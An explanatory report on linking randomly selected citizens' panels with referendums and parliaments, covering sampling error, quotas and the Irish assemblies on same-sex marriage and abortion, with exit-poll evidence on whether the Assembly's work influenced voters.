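# Coupling randomly selected panels with mass votes and standing institutions

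## What does it mean to couple a panel chosen by lot with a mass vote or a parliament?

Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lottery. Ancient Athens filled most of its offices this way, and many countries still draw trial juries by lot. In recent decades, governments and civil-society groups have also used lotteries to bring together a few dozen residents, or a hundred, give them time and expert witnesses to consider a policy question, and ask for their recommendations. Such a group is called a panel or, in political science, a deliberative mini-public. A citizens' assembly is a large panel, often of about 100 people, that meets over several weekends. Panels have multiplied since 2010, and *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) reports that the main international databases have documented well over a thousand.

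Most panels can only advise, so their effect depends on who receives their work. Coupling a panel with the whole electorate or a parliament means planning how the panel's output will feed into that body's decision, or how that body's input will reach the panel. Ireland has put proposals from citizens' assemblies to referendum, Oregon has sent every voter a panel's findings on a ballot measure, and Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has attached a permanent council chosen by lot to its parliament.

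### Votes on issues

In a mass vote, the whole electorate decides an issue rather than choosing a representative. According to *Citizens' assemblies and direct democracy* (Stojanović, 2023), such votes differ mainly in who can start them and whether the result is binding. A government or parliament can call a referendum, or a constitution can require one, as Ireland's does for every amendment. Citizens can also force a vote by petition. In Switzerland, 50,000 signatures within 100 days will put a law passed by parliament before the voters, and 100,000 signatures within 18 months will do the same for a constitutional amendment proposed by the petitioners. A proposal written by petitioners is called a ballot initiative.

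The word "citizens" slightly overstates the role of ordinary people in these initiatives. Gathering signatures takes money, lawyers and an existing network, and Parkinson (2020), in *The Roles of Referendums in Deliberative Systems*, observes that lobby groups and parties launch most initiatives or soon take them over. Binding and advisory votes can also differ less in practice than their legal status suggests. The Brexit referendum was legally advisory, but British politicians treated it as binding. Switzerland's 2014 initiative against mass immigration was binding, but Stojanović notes that the country did not implement it, because doing so would probably have ended its agreements with the European Union.

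### Depth against breadth

Panels and mass votes have opposite strengths. *The Deliberative Referendum* (Hendriks and Wagenaar 2023) contrasts the "mini-public" with the "maxi-public", and borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between slow, reflective thinking and fast, reflexive thinking. Panel members have days to question experts and must explain their views to people who don't share them. Most voters follow the campaign alongside a job, and each casts one ballot among millions. Since that ballot will almost never decide the result, they have little reason to spend several weekends studying the question.

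Enlarging the panel doesn't remove the trade-off, because each member gets less time to speak. If 99 people share sixty hours of discussion equally, each can speak for about 36 minutes, but among three million people each would get less than a tenth of a second. Small tables working in parallel give each person much more time, but then nobody hears more than a small part of the discussion. A small panel, however, leaves out nearly everybody, which is why critics complain that panels bypass the public.

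How much accuracy does smallness cost? For a simple random sample the usual measure is the margin of error. If a share *p* of the public holds some view, then in about 95 of 100 random draws of *n* people the share in the sample will fall within

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

of the true one. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, at *p* = 0.5. Ireland's assembly of 2016 had 99 members besides its chair, which gives 1.96 × √(0.25/99) ≈ 0.098, or about 10 percentage points. Oregon's early review panels had 24, which gives 1.96 × √(0.25/24) ≈ 0.200, or 20 points. So if the public were split exactly in half, a perfectly random panel of 99 could easily arrive with anything from 40% to 60% in favour, and one of 24 with anything from 30% to 70%. A 14-to-10 division among 24 people says next to nothing about which way the public leans.

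The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. Getting it down to 3 percentage points would take nearly 1,100 people, which is normal for an opinion poll but far too many for a conversation.

### Why a real panel is not a random sample

That arithmetic assumes that nobody refuses, but many people do. Organisers usually invite thousands of residents at random, then draw the panel from the pool of people who accept. They know each resident's chance of being invited but not the chance that he or she will accept. This matters because the margin of sampling error applies only where everyone has a known and non-zero chance of inclusion, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research, AAPOR (2023), in *Margin of Sampling Error*. In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, Flanigan, Gupta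 and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate the missing probabilities from survey data, which is a reasonable repair but adds assumptions of its own. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes the typical pool as highly self-selected, both politically and demographically, and adds that some panelists drop out around the first day.

The standard remedy is stratification, which means setting quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. Suppose 30% of a population are graduates, but graduates accept invitations so much more readily that they make up 240 of the 400 volunteers. A panel of 40 that mirrors the population needs 12 graduates and 28 others. The lottery then no longer gives every volunteer an equal chance, because each graduate has a 5% chance of a seat (12 out of 240) and each non-graduate has a 17.5% chance (28 out of 160).

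Half a dozen overlapping quotas can make volunteers' chances of selection extremely unequal. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) examined ten real panels. In the one with the biggest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal lottery would have given each of them a 6.4% chance. A selection method then in wide use gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less. The paper's replacement method raises the lowest chance as far as the quotas allow, which for this panel was 2.6%. Several organisers have since adopted it.

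Quotas reduce a panel's margin of error when the quota trait predicts opinion, because they fix that trait's share of the panel instead of leaving it to chance. But a quota for graduates doesn't correct for differences between graduates who volunteer and those who ignore the invitation. The margins of 10 and 20 points are therefore a rough guide to the random error in an ideal lottery, and a real panel's error could be somewhat smaller or much larger.

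There is some evidence that the usual quotas do little to make a panel's opinions more representative. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a population, repeatedly drew panels of 40 from it, and compared the distribution of concern about climate change in each panel with that in the whole group. Their error measure is roughly the fraction of seats that would have to change hands for the two to match. Plain random draws had an average error of 0.0939, a little under four seats in 40. Quotas on seven demographic traits did no better, at 0.0945, and adding a quota for party gave 0.0910, even though party and climate concern were moderately correlated. Only a quota on climate concern itself reduced the error substantially, to 0.0353, or between one and two seats.

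Nobody in that exercise could refuse to take part, so it doesn't test the main use of demographic quotas, which is to correct a demographic skew among volunteers. It does weaken the common assumption that a panel matching the population in age and region will also roughly match it in opinion. An organiser who wants a panel balanced on the issue should probably ask people for their views on it before drawing the panel.

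### Why a panel's final vote is not a forecast

Even a perfectly sampled panel's closing vote would be a poor prediction of a referendum, because its members have spent weeks weighing arguments and the public hasn't. If 99 people arrive almost evenly divided and finish with a vote of 70 to 29, some have changed their minds, but the sample may be as representative as it was at the start. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues describe the ideal panel as a simulation of the whole population meeting under good conditions for weighing arguments. Such a panel estimates what the public would think after study, while a poll estimates what the public thinks now and a referendum records what voters think after a campaign.

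The margin-of-error formula also requires independent draws, but by the last weekend the members' views are not independent, because they have heard the same witnesses and, above all, each other. Another panel with other witnesses might reach a different conclusion, and the margin of error does not account for that. So when a panel and an electorate disagree, the cause could be chance, self-selection, study or the particular briefing, and we cannot distinguish these causes from the two vote totals alone.

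### An old distrust of referendums

Deliberative democracy is a school of political theory in which a decision earns its legitimacy from a public exchange of reasons. For a long time most of its adherents disliked referendums, even though referendums let citizens decide issues directly. Parkinson, who had judged referendums harshly in earlier work, lists the objections: whoever sets the question can manipulate the agenda, a bare majority can override everyone else, symbols displace argument, and voters get a yes-or-no choice they had no hand in shaping. Critics added that voters in a secret ballot never have to give a reason, that richer campaigns can drown out poorer ones, and that minorities may lose rights. Many concluded that elected representatives, who at least have to argue with one another in public, were better deliberators.

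Two lines of thought softened this criticism. The simpler one, which Parkinson calls additive, accepts the criticism and places a panel before the vote to improve the question or the information. The other, which he calls summative, holds that critics should have judged the political system as a whole and asked what each part contributes, because no single institution is equally good at setting the agenda, weighing reasons and reaching a binding decision. A referendum contributes a moment of decision and gives politicians a reason to address concerns that ordinary people voice. Swiss governments consult widely before they legislate partly because a petition could force a referendum on the finished law.

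Parkinson goes further and argues that panels can work better when a vote will follow. Members of British Columbia's 2004 assembly on electoral reform knew that their work would lead to a referendum, so they had reason to consider which proposals the public might accept as well as which they themselves preferred.

The systemic argument is easy to stretch too far. Parkinson's account of Switzerland includes a long run of anti-immigration initiatives that failed at the polls until 2009 but still shifted opinion and forced changes in the law. These initiatives influenced the system, but that doesn't show whether they made Swiss debate more reasoned. We can also infer little about a particular referendum from the general case for referendums, because so much depends on context. For example, the winning side takes more than 70% in over a third of Swiss initiative votes, while in California a quarter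 of decisions are won with less than 55%.

### Designed coupling, tight and loose

The vocabulary of coupling comes largely from *Coupling citizens and elites in deliberative systems* (2015) by Carolyn Hendriks, who is not the Frank Hendriks cited above. Links between citizens' discussions and official ones can arise by themselves, through the press or a well-connected activist. Hendriks uses "designed coupling" to mean institutional mechanisms that link sites of deliberation that would otherwise stay separate.

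In *'Coupling'*, Hendriks (2016) studies an inquiry into energy that the Public Accounts Committee of the New South Wales parliament held in 2012. The committee commissioned a foundation to run two citizens' juries, one in Sydney and one in the country town of Tamworth, with 54 randomly selected members between them. The juries met four or five times over ten weeks and each wrote a report, which the committee considered in preparing its own. Hendriks gives much of the credit to the committee's chair, who started the process, kept colleagues informed and encouraged them to attend and talk with the jurors. She concludes that a formal link between two institutions also needs somebody inside the receiving institution who wants it. Because this is a single case with an unusually committed chair, it can't show how well a designed link would work under an indifferent chair.

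Hendriks writes about the strength of such links. This report calls a coupling tight if the next body must act on the panel's output or answer it, and loose if that body may ignore it. In 2020 the Swiss Green party proposed a very tight coupling, with a climate council of 200 residents drawn by lot for six years. Any constitutional amendment supported by two thirds of the council would have gone to parliament as though 100,000 citizens had signed it, and then to a popular vote unless the council withdrew it. According to Stojanović, the lower house rejected the proposal in December 2021 by 136 votes to 33.

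Oregon's arrangement is hard to place on this scale. The state guaranteed delivery of the panel's findings to every voter, but no voter had to read them. The coupling is loose by the definition, and it could hardly be otherwise with a secret ballot.

### Four places for a panel

Hendriks and Wagenaar sort couplings with referendums by the job the panel does:

- A *referendum-preparing* panel works before there is a question, and helps to decide what voters will be asked.
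- A *referendum-scrutinising* panel takes a question that is already fixed, examines it and reports to the voters.
- A *referendum-elaborating* panel comes after the vote and works out what the result should mean in practice.

Ireland is the usual example of a preparing panel and Oregon of a scrutinising one. Elaborating panels are rarer. *Democratic innovations in local governance systems* describes two municipalities where voters rejected the council's plan for reducing waste, leaving the council without a policy. Each council then called a citizens' assembly to help develop one. Neither municipality had planned to combine a vote with an assembly.

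A panel's position relative to the vote limits what it can do. A panel that prepares a referendum can change the proposal but has no control over the campaign, which may be months or years away. A panel that scrutinises a proposal works close to the voters' decision but cannot change the text, even if it finds the text badly drafted. A panel that elaborates the result after a vote may not reopen it, and a "no" can be very hard to interpret.

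A fourth type ties the panel to a parliament and needs no mass vote. The New South Wales juries and Ostbelgien's council are examples. The panel reports to a few dozen politicians, who, unlike an electorate, can question it, bargain over its proposals and explain a refusal, though they can also quietly take no action on its report.

Panels can also be placed at more specific points in the process. Stojanović suggests that campaigners could test the wording of an initiative on about 20 randomly chosen people over two weekends before they start collecting signatures, or that a third of a parliament's members could have the right to demand a panel on a disputed bill. The table uses five broad stages and shows who acts at each in the three main cases.

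| Stage | Ireland | Oregon | Ostbelgien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Government and parliament choose the panel's topics | Petitioners put a measure on the ballot | Permanent citizens' council chooses topics |
| Drafting | Panel recommends; government and parliament write the amendment | Petitioners | Citizens' assembly recommends; parliament and government turn this into measures |
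| Informing | Independent public commission; campaigns | Review panel, through its Citizens' Statement; campaigns | No mass vote to inform |
| Ratifying | Voters | Voters | Parliament |
| Following up | Government and parliament | Legislature and state agencies | Permanent citizens' council, with parliament |

People chosen by lot appear in the drafting row in Ireland, the informing row in Oregon, and nearly every row except ratification in Ostbelgien. In all three places, voters or their elected representatives still handle ratification, the act that gives a text its force. The drafting row includes more than one step, particularly in Ireland, where the panel wrote recommendations and politicians had to turn them into constitutional text before anyone could vote.

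## How did Ireland get from a panel's recommendation to a constitutional referendum?

The Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, can pass a bill proposing a constitutional amendment, but the amendment takes effect only if a majority of those voting in a referendum approve it. In 1983 voters approved the Eighth Amendment (Article 40.3.3 of the constitution), which gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. A 2013 law allowed abortion where pregnancy endangered the woman's life. In a January 2018 speech, published as MerrionStreet's *Report of the Joint Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution*, the health minister explained that parliament could not go further without changing the constitution.

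Irish politicians who want to amend the constitution must hold a referendum, but they don't have to propose an amendment, and citizens can't force a vote by petition. Parliament could therefore decline to convene a panel, ignore its advice, or accept the advice and never set a date for a referendum. Courant (2021), in *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms*, suggests that the referendum requirement also explains much of Irish politicians' enthusiasm for panels. If politicians need voters' approval anyway, it makes sense to consult a sample of them first.

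### Marriage: one weekend, then two years

After the 2008 financial crisis, a group of Irish academics campaigned for a citizens' assembly on political reform, and in 2011 they ran a weekend pilot with 100 people to show politicians how one might work. The academics wanted a panel of citizens only, while Labour, one of the two parties in the new coalition government, wanted an equal mix of citizens, politicians and experts. They settled on the Convention on the Constitution, with 66 citizens drawn by lot, 33 politicians and an independent chair. It first met in December 2012.

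Same-sex marriage was one of the eight topics on the Convention's original list. The constitution didn't define marriage, but the courts had read it as the union of a man and a woman, so an ordinary law extending marriage to same-sex couples would have been open to challenge. The Convention took up the topic on the weekend of 13 and 14 April 2013. On Saturday, according to the programme in the Convention on the Constitution's *Amending the Constitution to provide for same-sex marriage* (2013), the members heard from lawyers and a professor of family therapy, then from three groups in favour of change and three religious bodies, with discussion at small tables in between. They also had 1,077 public submissions to draw on, according to the Oireachtas' *Third Report of the Constitutional Convention* (2013).

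The Convention's academic and legal advisers usually drafted the ballot paper on Saturday night, and members had part of Sunday morning to amend it. On this occasion, 79% voted for a constitutional change to allow same-sex marriage, 19% voted against and 1% gave no opinion. Members also chose between a permissive amendment, saying that the state *may* enact laws for same-sex marriage, and a directive one, saying that it *shall*. They preferred the directive version by 78% to 17%. In addition, 81% wanted new laws on parentage and guardianship to accompany the change.

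Those percentages include the politicians, who held a third of the seats. Assuming full attendance, about two thirds of the citizens must have voted yes to produce a total of 79%, even if every politician voted yes.

The government had promised to respond to each report within four months of publication and to say when it would hold a referendum on any amendment it accepted. The marriage report was published on 2 July 2013 (Oireachtas, 2013). The government formally replied on 17 December, about six weeks late and shortly after the cabinet had agreed to hold a referendum in the first half of 2015. The justice minister said his department would spend the next 12 months working on the wording and the bill with the Attorney General, the government's legal adviser (MerrionStreet, *Referendum on same-sex marriage to take place in first half of 2015*).

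The government's bill followed in January 2015. Its wording, that two people could marry "without distinction as to their sex", matched neither of the Convention's formulas. It arguably went further than the directive version, because it wrote the right into the constitution instead of requiring parliament to legislate for it. On 22 May 2015, 62% of voters approved the amendment.

### Abortion: five weekends and four ballots

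Parliament approved a successor panel, the Citizens' Assembly, in July 2016. It had 99 citizen members and no politicians, and Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge, chaired it. Abortion came first on its list of five topics. Farrell, Suiter and Harris (2018), in *'Systematizing' constitutional deliberation*, trace that priority to pressure from the United Nations Human Rights Committee, polls favouring a more liberal law, and a minority government that needed the support of Katherine Zappone, an independent member of parliament who had made the issue a condition of joining.

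The Assembly spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. Laffoy had planned four, but she told a parliamentary committee that she added another in January because the law was so complex and she didn't want to rush the vote into half a day (Oireachtas, 2017). The members heard from 25 experts, first on the existing law and then on foetal abnormality, rape, and the experience of women who travelled to Britain. Laffoy chose experts she thought could be impartial, except on ethics, where the members heard an overview and then one "pro-life" and one "pro-choice" perspective. On the fourth weekend they listened to recordings of six women affected by the Eighth Amendment and questioned 17 advocacy groups.

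The public sent in more than 13,000 submissions, by Laffoy's count. No member could read them all, so the staff published them online, drew a random sample for the members and set aside time to discuss the sample.

The members voted on 22 and 23 April 2017 in a series of ballots, where each result determined the next question. They first voted on whether to keep Article 40.3.3 in full. According to the Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot 1* (2023), a majority for keeping it would have ended the process, but 87% voted against.

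Next, the members had to choose between deleting the article and replacing or amending it. Donegal Daily's *Citizens Assembly vote to amend Ireland's abortion laws* (2017) reports that 50 voted to replace or amend it, 39 voted to delete it, and two gave no opinion. The Assembly's rules counted only those who expressed a view, so the majority was 50 out of 89, or 56%.

In the third ballot, members chose between two replacement clauses. One would explicitly authorise parliament to legislate on abortion and on any rights of the unborn and of the pregnant woman, while the other would deal with those matters in the constitution itself. The Citizens' Assembly's *Result of Ballot 3* (2023) gives 51 votes (57%) for authorising parliament, 38 for the alternative and three without an opinion.

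Some of these majorities support much stronger conclusions than others. Six members changing sides would have reversed the second ballot, and seven would have reversed the third. The margin of error was about 10 points, so another panel hearing the same evidence could easily have preferred deletion. The 87% vote against keeping the article is much harder to attribute to chance in the selection of members.

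The last ballot asked which reasons should make an abortion lawful, and up to what stage of pregnancy. Each of the 13 possible reasons won a majority. The most permissive, abortion without restriction as to reason, received 64%. According to RTÉ's *Abortion*, 48% of those supporters chose a limit of 12 weeks. That was less than a third of the members voting, but 12 weeks was the strictest limit on offer, so the whole 64% supported allowing abortion up to at least that point.

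### What the parliamentary committee changed

The Convention's reports had gone to parliament for debate and a government reply. For abortion, parliament added a step by sending the Assembly's report to a special committee of 21 members from both houses. It set up the committee on 4 April 2017, nearly three weeks before the Assembly voted, so the report would go to the committee whatever the Assembly recommended. The committee held its first public session on 20 September and reported on 20 December.

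The committee's first change was to recommend deleting Article 40.3.3 of the constitution and putting nothing in its place, which lawyers call repeal *simpliciter*. It voted for this by 14 to 6 on 13 December, with its chair abstaining. In the Oireachtas' *Joint Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution debate* (2017), Jan O'Sullivan, who proposed the motion, said that making laws was already parliament's job, so a clause authorising it to do so would be unnecessary and confusing. Only three of the six opponents wanted to keep the article. The other three wanted to replace it with new text or to publish the future law alongside the referendum.

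The committee also narrowed the list of reasons. The table compares the Assembly's votes with the committee's recommendations and the plan the government published before the referendum.

| Reason for a lawful abortion | Assembly, April 2017 | Committee, December 2017 | Government's plan, March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the woman's life or health | 78% to 99%, depending on the risk | Yes | Yes |
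| Foetal condition likely to be fatal before or shortly after birth | 89% | Yes | Yes |
| Significant foetal abnormality, not likely to be fatal | 80% | No | No |
| Rape | 89% | Only under the 12-week rule | Only under the 12-week rule |
| Socio-economic reasons | 72%, up to 22 weeks | Only under the 12-week rule | Only under the 12-week rule |
| No reason required | 64%, up to 12 weeks | Yes, up to 12 weeks | Yes, up to 12 weeks |

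The treatment of rape shows how the committee handled practical problems with the Assembly's recommendations. Allowing abortion on the separate ground of rape had 89% support in the Assembly, but the committee heard that somebody would then have to decide whether each woman was telling the truth. A conviction could take three years, and a special panel to verify claims would put the woman through something close to a trial. The committee instead drew on another of the Assembly's recommendations and voted 12 to 5 to let any woman end a pregnancy within 12 weeks without giving a reason, so nobody would have to prove rape.

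The committee disagreed with the Assembly on socio-economic reasons and non-fatal abnormalities. Those grounds had 72% and 80% support, so the committee was not just cutting the Assembly's weakest proposals. But its members would have to vote on the eventual law. Their report showed the government what a cross-party majority might accept, which a panel of citizens could not do. Three members refused to sign it and published their own report, according to Harris (2018) in *Bridging representative and direct democracy*.

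The government followed the committee's approach to abortion law but returned to the Assembly's approach to the constitution. Its referendum bill would replace Article 40.3.3 with a clause confirming that parliament may regulate abortion. The Assembly had narrowly voted for this repeal-and-replace design, but the government's clause was simpler than the Assembly's version and did not mention the rights of the unborn or of the woman.

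### Showing voters the law to follow

The referendum would let parliament legislate, so several committee members asked for an outline of the law before the vote to show voters what they would be making possible. Others worried about delay, and one pointed out that parliament could amend the text afterwards.

The Government of Ireland's *Regulation of Termination of Pregnancy* (2018), published on 8 March, listed 21 policies. The Department of Health's *General Scheme of a Bill to Regulate Termination of Pregnancy* (2018) followed on 27 March with a fuller outline, which had separate headings for health risks, fatal conditions, early pregnancy, conscientious objection and offences. In the referendum, voters decided only whether parliament should have the power to make such laws, not whether to approve these proposals.

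On 25 May 2018, 66.4% voted yes, on a turnout of almost 65%. Courant notes that this was close to the 64% of the Assembly vote for abortion without restriction as to reason, but that was a different question from the one on the referendum ballot.

The government published the full bill on 1 October, and it became law before the end of the year. A later ministerial answer, published by the Oireachtas (2021), confirms that the grounds for abortion stayed the same as in the outline. Politicians were not legally bound to keep them, since the outline was a political promise.

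The next table gives the dates for both cases, with the time since the previous step in brackets.

| Step | Marriage | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Panel begins work on the topic | 13 April 2013 | November 2016 |
| Panel votes | 14 April 2013 (1 day) | 22–23 April 2017 (about 5 months) |
| Report published or sent to parliament | 2 July 2013 (11 weeks) | 29 June 2017 (10 weeks) |
| Parliamentary committee reports | No such step | 20 December 2017 (25 weeks) |
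| Government commits itself to a referendum | Formal reply, 17 December 2013 (24 weeks) | Cabinet approval, 29 January 2018 (6 weeks) |
| Referendum | 22 May 2015 (17 months) | 25 May 2018 (4 months) |
| Total from panel's vote to referendum | 25 months | 13 months |

The abortion referendum came about twice as quickly after the panel's vote as the marriage referendum did, even though abortion was more divisive and went through an extra stage. Most of the difference comes from the 17 months between the government's formal reply on marriage and the marriage referendum.

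### Politicians inside the panel or after it

The second panel, unlike the first, had no politicians. According to Courant, members of parliament did not want to be seen taking a position on abortion. One told him that some voters had made clear on the doorstep that they would decide their vote on that issue alone. Farrell and colleagues also think this is the likely reason. There had been few complaints about including politicians in the first panel, the Convention. Surveys found that its citizens didn't feel the politicians dominated, and both groups spoke well of the arrangement.

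The Assembly had no politician members, so politicians joined the discussion only after it had reported. The Convention had 33 seats for politicians, and 52 members of parliament took turns in them. They heard the same evidence as the citizens and voted alongside them, so they were already somewhat familiar with a proposal when it reached parliament. In the abortion case, a separate group of politicians examined the Assembly's finished report, called its own witnesses and voted publicly by name. Readers can therefore see exactly where the politicians disagreed with the citizens, which the Convention's combined percentages don't show.

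The panels also differed in how much time they had. The Convention gave most topics a single weekend. An official comparison of the two bodies acknowledges that this left comparatively little time for detail and that the timetable limited changes to the ballot papers (Citizens' Assembly, 2023). One weekend may have been enough for a fairly simple question about marriage, but it would have been hard to consider 13 grounds for abortion and a time limit for each on the same schedule.

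The Convention, however, could choose two topics of its own. After consulting the public, it chose reform of the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, and economic, social and cultural rights. The Assembly had to work from parliament's list, though it obtained extra weekends for some topics.

For both panels, government lawyers wrote the wording put to voters. This made little difference for marriage, where the government's text did at least what the panel had asked. It mattered more for blasphemy, another of the Convention's topics, where 53% of members preferred to replace the offence with a ban on incitement to religious hatred and 38% preferred to remove it altogether. The amendment that voters approved in 2018 only removed it.

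Both panels also had trouble with recruitment. Polling companies recruited members door to door, and the political scientist David Farrell, who advised the Convention, told Courant that the Convention's recruiters had taken shortcuts, including selecting some people who knew each other. In the Assembly, a recruiter found seven replacement members through friends and family. The replacements attended only one weekend, in January 2018, so they could not have affected the abortion ballots nine months earlier. The Assembly paid members no fee and had high turnover, needing 152 people over its lifetime to fill 99 seats.

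### What happened to the other recommendations

Marriage and abortion were only a small part of what the two panels proposed. The Convention made 38 recommendations, 18 of which needed a constitutional amendment. The table lists the outcomes for both panels, mostly from Courant's record, which runs to late 2020.

| Panel and topic | Recommendations | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Convention: same-sex marriage | 2 | Referendum passed, 2015; supporting legislation |
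| Convention: presidential term and candidates | 3 | One went to referendum and lost, 2015 |
| Convention: blasphemy | 2 | Referendum passed, 2018 |
| Convention: voting age | 1 | Government promised a referendum for 2015, then deferred it |
| Convention: votes for citizens abroad | 1 | Government promised a referendum, with none held by late 2020 |
| Convention: women in the home and in politics | 5 | Task force, then a new assembly on gender equality |
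| Convention: electoral system | 10 | Plans for an electoral commission |
| Convention: Dáil reform | 12 | Parliament adopted most of them in 2016 |
| Convention: economic, social and cultural rights | 2 | Government rejected both |
| Assembly: abortion | 3 sets, plus 5 on wider policy | Referendum passed and law enacted, 2018 |
| Assembly: climate change | 13 | Parliamentary committee; some influence on the 2019 climate plan |
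| Assembly: ageing population | 15, plus 6 on wider policy | Health minister considering some, 2019 |
| Assembly: how to hold referendums | 8 | No reply by late 2020 |
| Assembly: fixed-term parliaments | 7 | No reply by late 2020 |

Exact totals for "legislated" and "dropped" would be misleadingly precise, because many recommendations ended up somewhere in between. The government could accept a proposal and postpone it for years, or hand it to another body. The largest group that parliament clearly adopted, on Dáil reform, mostly needed changes to the chamber's own rules rather than a law or referendum.

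The two panels led to four referendums between 2015 and 2018, three of which passed. The assembly on gender equality led to two more in March 2024, and voters rejected both, so three of the six passed. Later assemblies on biodiversity loss and drug use had not led to a referendum by the end of 2024.

Support within a panel did not reliably predict which proposals reached the voters. The Convention voted 94% to 6% to give citizens a say in nominating presidential candidates, and only 50% to 47% to lower the minimum age for candidates. Of the two, the government put only the lower age limit to a referendum, and voters rejected it. In the Convention, 83% also wanted citizens to be able to start their own initiatives, which would have weakened politicians' control over what goes to a vote. Courant describes the government's approach as "cherry picking".

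### Did the assemblies postpone hard decisions?

When the Citizens' Assembly began in 2016, some left-wing supporters of abortion rights accused the government of "kicking the can down the road". Polls already showed majority support for a more liberal law, at least in some circumstances, so these critics wanted parliament to debate the matter and call a referendum without the expense of a panel. Carolan (2013), in *Ireland's Constitutional Convention Considers Same-Sex Marriage*, had raised a similar worry about the Convention, warning that it might be a diversion that let the political establishment quietly defuse demands for serious reform.

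The critics were probably right that the government gave citizens the question partly to avoid blame, because its own members were afraid to answer it. There was also a delay of 11 months between parliament's resolution in July 2016 and the Assembly's report. If parliament was ready to act in 2016, most of that time was unnecessary.

But parliament was probably not ready. The last referendum on abortion had been in 2002, and politicians who wouldn't discuss the issue with voters were unlikely to agree on a new law on their own. Even after the Assembly reported, the prime minister, Leo Varadkar, wondered whether the public would go as far as its members had. By then, campaigners who had distrusted the Assembly had become less sceptical, partly because they had watched its members' questions online, and demonstrators used signs to tell the government to listen to it. The panel gave them a concrete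 proposal to demand. Whether it also changed voters' minds is a separate question, but the charge that it was a way to postpone a decision looks weak on abortion, because the referendum took place within 13 months of the panel's vote.

It holds up better for electoral reform, which Carolan particularly had in mind. Politicians have an obvious interest in keeping the system that elected them. The Convention voted 86% in favour of larger constituencies, with at least five seats each. The government did not formally reply on the electoral system until December 2014, a year and a half after the members had voted, and Courant lists the electoral commission as the only result.

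The Irish Assembly was formally coupled to the government, which had undertaken to respond to every recommendation. Yet Farrell and colleagues found that by October 2018 the government had not responded on three of the Assembly's five topics. The two topics that advanced, abortion and climate change, had each received a special parliamentary committee. A committee may well help, since it makes particular politicians responsible for dealing with a report, but the government may also have reserved committees for subjects on which it already felt pressure to act.

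A stronger arrangement is to promise the referendum before the panel makes its proposal, as the Canadian provinces of British Columbia, for its 2004 assembly, and Ontario did. Both assemblies' proposals failed. British Columbia's won 58% of the vote but needed 60%, and Ontario's won 37%. An advance promise stops a government from shelving a proposal it dislikes, but it leaves less room for a stage like the Irish committee's, where politicians can find practical problems and revise the plan before the public votes.

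## Does a panel's work carry over to the referendum?

A referendum result can match a panel's recommendation because voters heard the panel's conclusions and gave them some weight, or because the panel recommended what most voters already wanted. The panel influenced the vote only in the first case, but the result alone can't show which case it was. Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum offers the best chance of telling them apart, because researchers surveyed both voters and members of the Citizens' Assembly.

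### Voters who knew about the Assembly

On polling day, interviewers for the state broadcaster RTÉ and four universities questioned 3,779 people as they left 175 polling stations across all 40 constituencies. Elkink, Farrell and colleagues used the answers to work out how Yes voters differed from No voters in *The death of conservative Ireland?* (2020). In the sample, 69.4% said they had voted for the amendment, slightly more than the 66.4% in the official count.

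The researchers used three versions of the questionnaire to fit in more questions, and only one, given to about a third of the sample, covered the Assembly. It tested knowledge with three statements: that randomly selected citizens had discussed abortion there, that the only citizens represented were in favour of repeal (which is false), and that experts had informed the discussion. The same voters rated their trust in the Assembly from 0 to 10.

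The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes a voter's odds of voting Yes while the others stay fixed. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the voter's chance of voting Yes. A coefficient of *b* means one more unit of the characteristic multiplies the odds by e^*b*. The coefficient for correct answers about the Assembly was 0.347, so each additional correct answer multiplies the odds by about 1.4. The standard error was 0.129, which gives a 95% confidence interval for this multiplier of roughly 1.1 to 1.8.

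The table shows the coefficients as comparisons between two otherwise similar voters. All the comparisons come from the same model, which covers the 771 voters with complete answers.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | Comparison | Odds of a Yes vote multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the Assembly | 0.347 per correct answer | Three correct answers rather than none | 2.8 |
| Trust in the Assembly | 0.026 per point | 10 rather than 0 | 1.3 (not distinguishable from no effect) |
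| Church attendance | 0.866 | Less than weekly rather than weekly | 2.4 |
| Age | −0.033 per year | 30 years younger | 2.7 |
| Attitude to abortion | 0.786 per point | Five points more liberal on an 11-point scale | 51 |

The model understates the effect of age and religion because it holds a voter's attitude to abortion fixed, and they affect the vote largely through that attitude. This makes knowing about the Assembly seem to matter as much as they do. In a version that leaves out the attitude, attending church less than weekly multiplied the odds of a Yes vote by almost five. The raw differences are larger still. Only 38% of weekly churchgoers voted Yes, compared with 83% of everybody else, and support ran from 87% among voters under 25 to 30% among those over 75.

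The difference knowledge makes also depends on how likely a voter already was to vote Yes. One more correct answer would move somebody with a 50% chance of voting Yes to about 59%, but somebody at 95% only to about 96%. Attitudes to abortion predicted the vote so well that few people can have been near 50%. The researchers also used an algorithm to find the characteristics that best divided Yes from No voters. It selected church attendance, religion, party and age, but never knowledge of the Assembly, although two thirds of the sample had not answered the knowledge questions.

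The estimate also depends on how missing answers are treated. The main model leaves out anyone who skipped one of the three statements. Counting skipped statements as wrong answers cuts the coefficient to 0.179, which is still statistically significant but only about half as large.

### Why one exit poll can't show what caused the vote

Elkink and colleagues conclude that the Assembly improved the information available to voters and contributed to the decisive result. They may be right, but a survey taken on a single day can't establish it. Interviewers recorded people's knowledge and their votes at the same time, so people who already wanted repeal could have learned more because they had a good reason to follow news about a panel that agreed with them.

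Following politics closely could also explain both things. The researchers could not control for general political knowledge or satisfaction with the government, because those questions were in the other versions of the questionnaire.

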